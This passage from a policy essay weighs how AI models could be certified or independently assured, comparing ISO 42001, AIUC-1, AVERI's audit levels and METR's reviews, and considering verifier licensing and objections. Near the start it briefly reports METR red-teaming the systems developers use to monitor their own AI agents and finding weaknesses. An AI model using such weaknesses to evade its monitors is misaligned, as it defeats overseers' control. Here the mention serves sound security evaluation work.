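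Some parts of model safety are much easier to check. In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In October METR did the same at OpenAI with someone from the nonprofit Redwood Research, and again found new weaknesses. After the developer's repairs, a second team could repeat each attack to see whether it still worked. A certifier could sensibly start with these parts, since the security certificates with the best record also examine specific things that attackers exploit.

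### Five features of a useful endorsement

Evidence from other fields suggests what an endorsement of a model would need if buyers are to rely on it.

1. The endorser states its scope plainly. TRUSTe certified how websites handled personal data, while most visitors also cared about spam and spyware, and the seal misled them.
2. The endorsement expires when the model changes. Kwon and Johnson found that hospitals' promises about security brought only a short-lived benefit, and Cyber Essentials certificates, which have better evidence behind them, last only a year.
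3. The vendor neither chooses nor pays the assessor. The reform in Gujarat took both powers away from the plants, and false reports of compliance fell by about 80%.
4. A second team re-checks a random sample of the assessor's work. This was also part of the Gujarat reform, and auditors outside it became more accurate after someone had re-measured one of their plants.
5. The endorser publishes failures and doubts. FedRAMP's doubts about GCC High reached the public 15 months after the approval, and only because journalists had obtained the documents.

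The evidence for independent assessors is the strongest because it comes from a randomised trial, although the trial can't separate the effect of independence from that of the re-checks. The evidence for expiry is the weakest because neither the hospital evidence nor the Cyber Essentials evidence involves a product that changes every few months. The case for expiry in AI therefore rests mostly on reasoning.

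#### How the proposals compare

Papakonstantinou and colleagues scored ten existing instruments for governing AI and found that none required evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. ISO 42001 did well on independent assurance and on covering a system's whole life, but got the lowest score for signaling to the market. That score seems too harsh, since vendors advertise the certificate. The greater risk is that buyers infer more about the product than the certificate establishes. An auditor can grant it without prompting the model, and it stays valid for three years even if the model changes.

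AIUC-1 is a newer standard for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The company behind it also arranges insurance for agents. The vendor still hires the auditor, but the auditor tests the agent itself and repeats the tests while the certificate lasts. Insurance might improve the incentives, because the insurer pays for harm caused by a badly tested agent it covers. That depends on how much of the risk the insurer keeps. An insurer that earned a fee for every certified vendor and passed the losses on to others would gain from lenient testing.

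Papakonstantinou and colleagues want an independent body to certify deployed systems in tiers. An organisation could earn the lowest tier with evidence that responsible companies already collect, such as test results and incident records, but would need to prove benefit to reach a higher one. They cite SOC 2 as a precedent because corporate buyers made it nearly compulsory without any law. But Delve's customers, who wanted a report quickly and cheaply, were also responding to that demand. Buyers could also misread a tier for proven benefit. A chatbot might save doctors hours of paperwork and still give dangerous answers to a few patients, and a buyer who saw its top-tier badge might think it was the safest product available.

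In January 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, proposed four levels of assurance for audits of frontier developers. The levels range from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive its auditors. With levels, a buyer could see how deep an audit went as well as whether the developer passed. But buyers could also mistake a high level for a sign that the model is safe, when a very thorough audit might have found serious problems.

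| | States its scope | Expires when the model changes | Vendor neither chooses nor pays the assessor | Random re-checks | Publishes failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | Yes, though the vendor proposes it | No | No | No | No |
| AIUC-1 | Yes, for a particular agent | Partly, through repeated tests | No | No | No |
| Outcome-based certification | Yes, for a system in use | Partly, through continuing evaluation | Yes, in principle | Partly, by reviewing whether certifiers agree | Not among its stated requirements |
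| AVERI's levels | Yes, including the depth of the audit | Only with continuous checks | The level doesn't settle this | The level doesn't settle this | The level doesn't settle this |
| METR at Anthropic | Yes, for each review | No, but each review names its date or models | Anthropic chooses but doesn't pay | No | Yes, apart from redactions |

METR's arrangement, which is not a certificate, does better on published failures than any of the certificates. METR publishes its reasoning and leaves readers to decide what to do with it. This suits researchers and governments better than an insurer's purchasing staff, who may have only an afternoon to decide.

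#### Approving the examiners

Governments could also decide who may act as an examiner. Connecticut has passed a law to pilot independent verification organizations, private bodies that check AI systems with the state's approval. California's Senate Bill 813, introduced in 2025, proposed that the attorney general designate private certifiers. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would instead let evaluators work without a licence.

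Licensing would keep out the least competent examiners, but the evidence suggests that it wouldn't achieve much by itself. Gujarat licensed its auditors, but they still reported falsely when the plants they audited chose and paid them. If a state approves ten verification organizations and lets each developer pick one, developers may come to choose the most lenient.

A state could run a pilot programme to test whether letting companies choose their own verifiers inflates pass rates. It could randomly assign verifiers to half of the companies that volunteered, let the other half choose their own, and have a separate team repeat a fifth of the tests in each group. If 90% of the companies that chose their verifier passed but only 70% passed when re-tested, while the original and repeat pass rates matched in the other group, the state would know that letting companies choose was the problem.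 It could then write the permanent rules accordingly.

A testing program could combine all five features. Developers could pay into a common fund, like the central pool that paid for plant audits in Gujarat. A body such as CAISI could assign evaluators and have a second team repeat some of the tests. When Anthropic announced METR's access, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Repeatable tests would require developers to keep old versions of their models available.

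The main obstacle is a shortage of good evaluators. Random assignment works only if there are enough to choose from, and METR could spare two and a half staff for its most recent assessment of Anthropic. Apollo argues that specialist evaluators can spread their expertise over several developers, but this would help only if most developers take part. The $2 billion from Anthropic and Accenture could train many evaluators. If the money went through a common fund, buyers would have less reason to worry about whom those evaluators were trying to please.

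### The case against demanding more assurance

Assurance costs small companies proportionally more. Suppose a thorough audit of a model costs $2 million. That is about 0.004% of yearly revenue for a company that makes $47 billion, but 20% for a start-up that makes $10 million. If buyers insisted on the audit, they might be left with a few large vendors, which would then have less reason to be careful. Papakonstantinou and colleagues answer that tiers would keep entry cheap, because companies could use evidence they already have. This is convincing for frontier developers, which run extensive tests anyway, but less so for a ten-person company that builds a product on someone else's model.

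A partial solution is to test each model once and let everyone who builds on it reuse the result, with a clear statement of what was tested so they know what they still need to check. A small company would then pay only to test its own instructions and tools. FedRAMP lets agencies reuse reviews in the same way. In both cases, a mistake in the shared review affects everyone who relies on it.

Certification could also slow the adoption of useful tools by keeping buyers on older models, as a fresh FedRAMP review of every model would. Small updates could instead get a short automatic re-test, with a full review only when a model gains new abilities or tools. This would shorten the delay, but it would also give developers an incentive to call every update small.

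Publishing failures can put the most open companies at a disadvantage. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that a developer that documents a weakness gives its competitors and anyone planning to sue it a list of its faults, while a developer that says little avoids this. Voluntary disclosure could therefore discourage developers from looking for weaknesses. This is a good reason to require the same disclosure from every certified company, but a weak reason to keep failures private. Developers also have a reasonable case for withholding details that would help an attacker or a rival, so METR's practice of listing the missing evidence is a useful compromise.

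Deep access creates a security risk. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An evaluator working inside several developers would be an attractive target, because breaking into it might reveal secrets from all of them. Developers that embed outside evaluators will need to check the evaluators' cybersecurity.

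Another scheme might also add to the confusion. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards and reports that firms are unsure which to follow and whom to hire to check them. Vendors can choose the easiest certification to earn, and buyers are unlikely to know which ones are hard.

The most serious objection to certification is that it can make buyers less safe by persuading them to stop checking. Suppose 100 unsafe AI products reach the market and buyers' own tests catch 40 of them, leaving 60 in use. Now suppose a certifier rejects 20 of the 100 first. If buyers still test the other 80 and catch 40% of them, 48 unsafe products remain in use. If buyers trust the certificate and stop testing, all 80 do, 20 more than with no certifier. A certifier that replaces buyers' own checks has to catch more than 40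 of the 100 to do any good, and nobody has yet shown how many unsafe models an AI certifier would catch.
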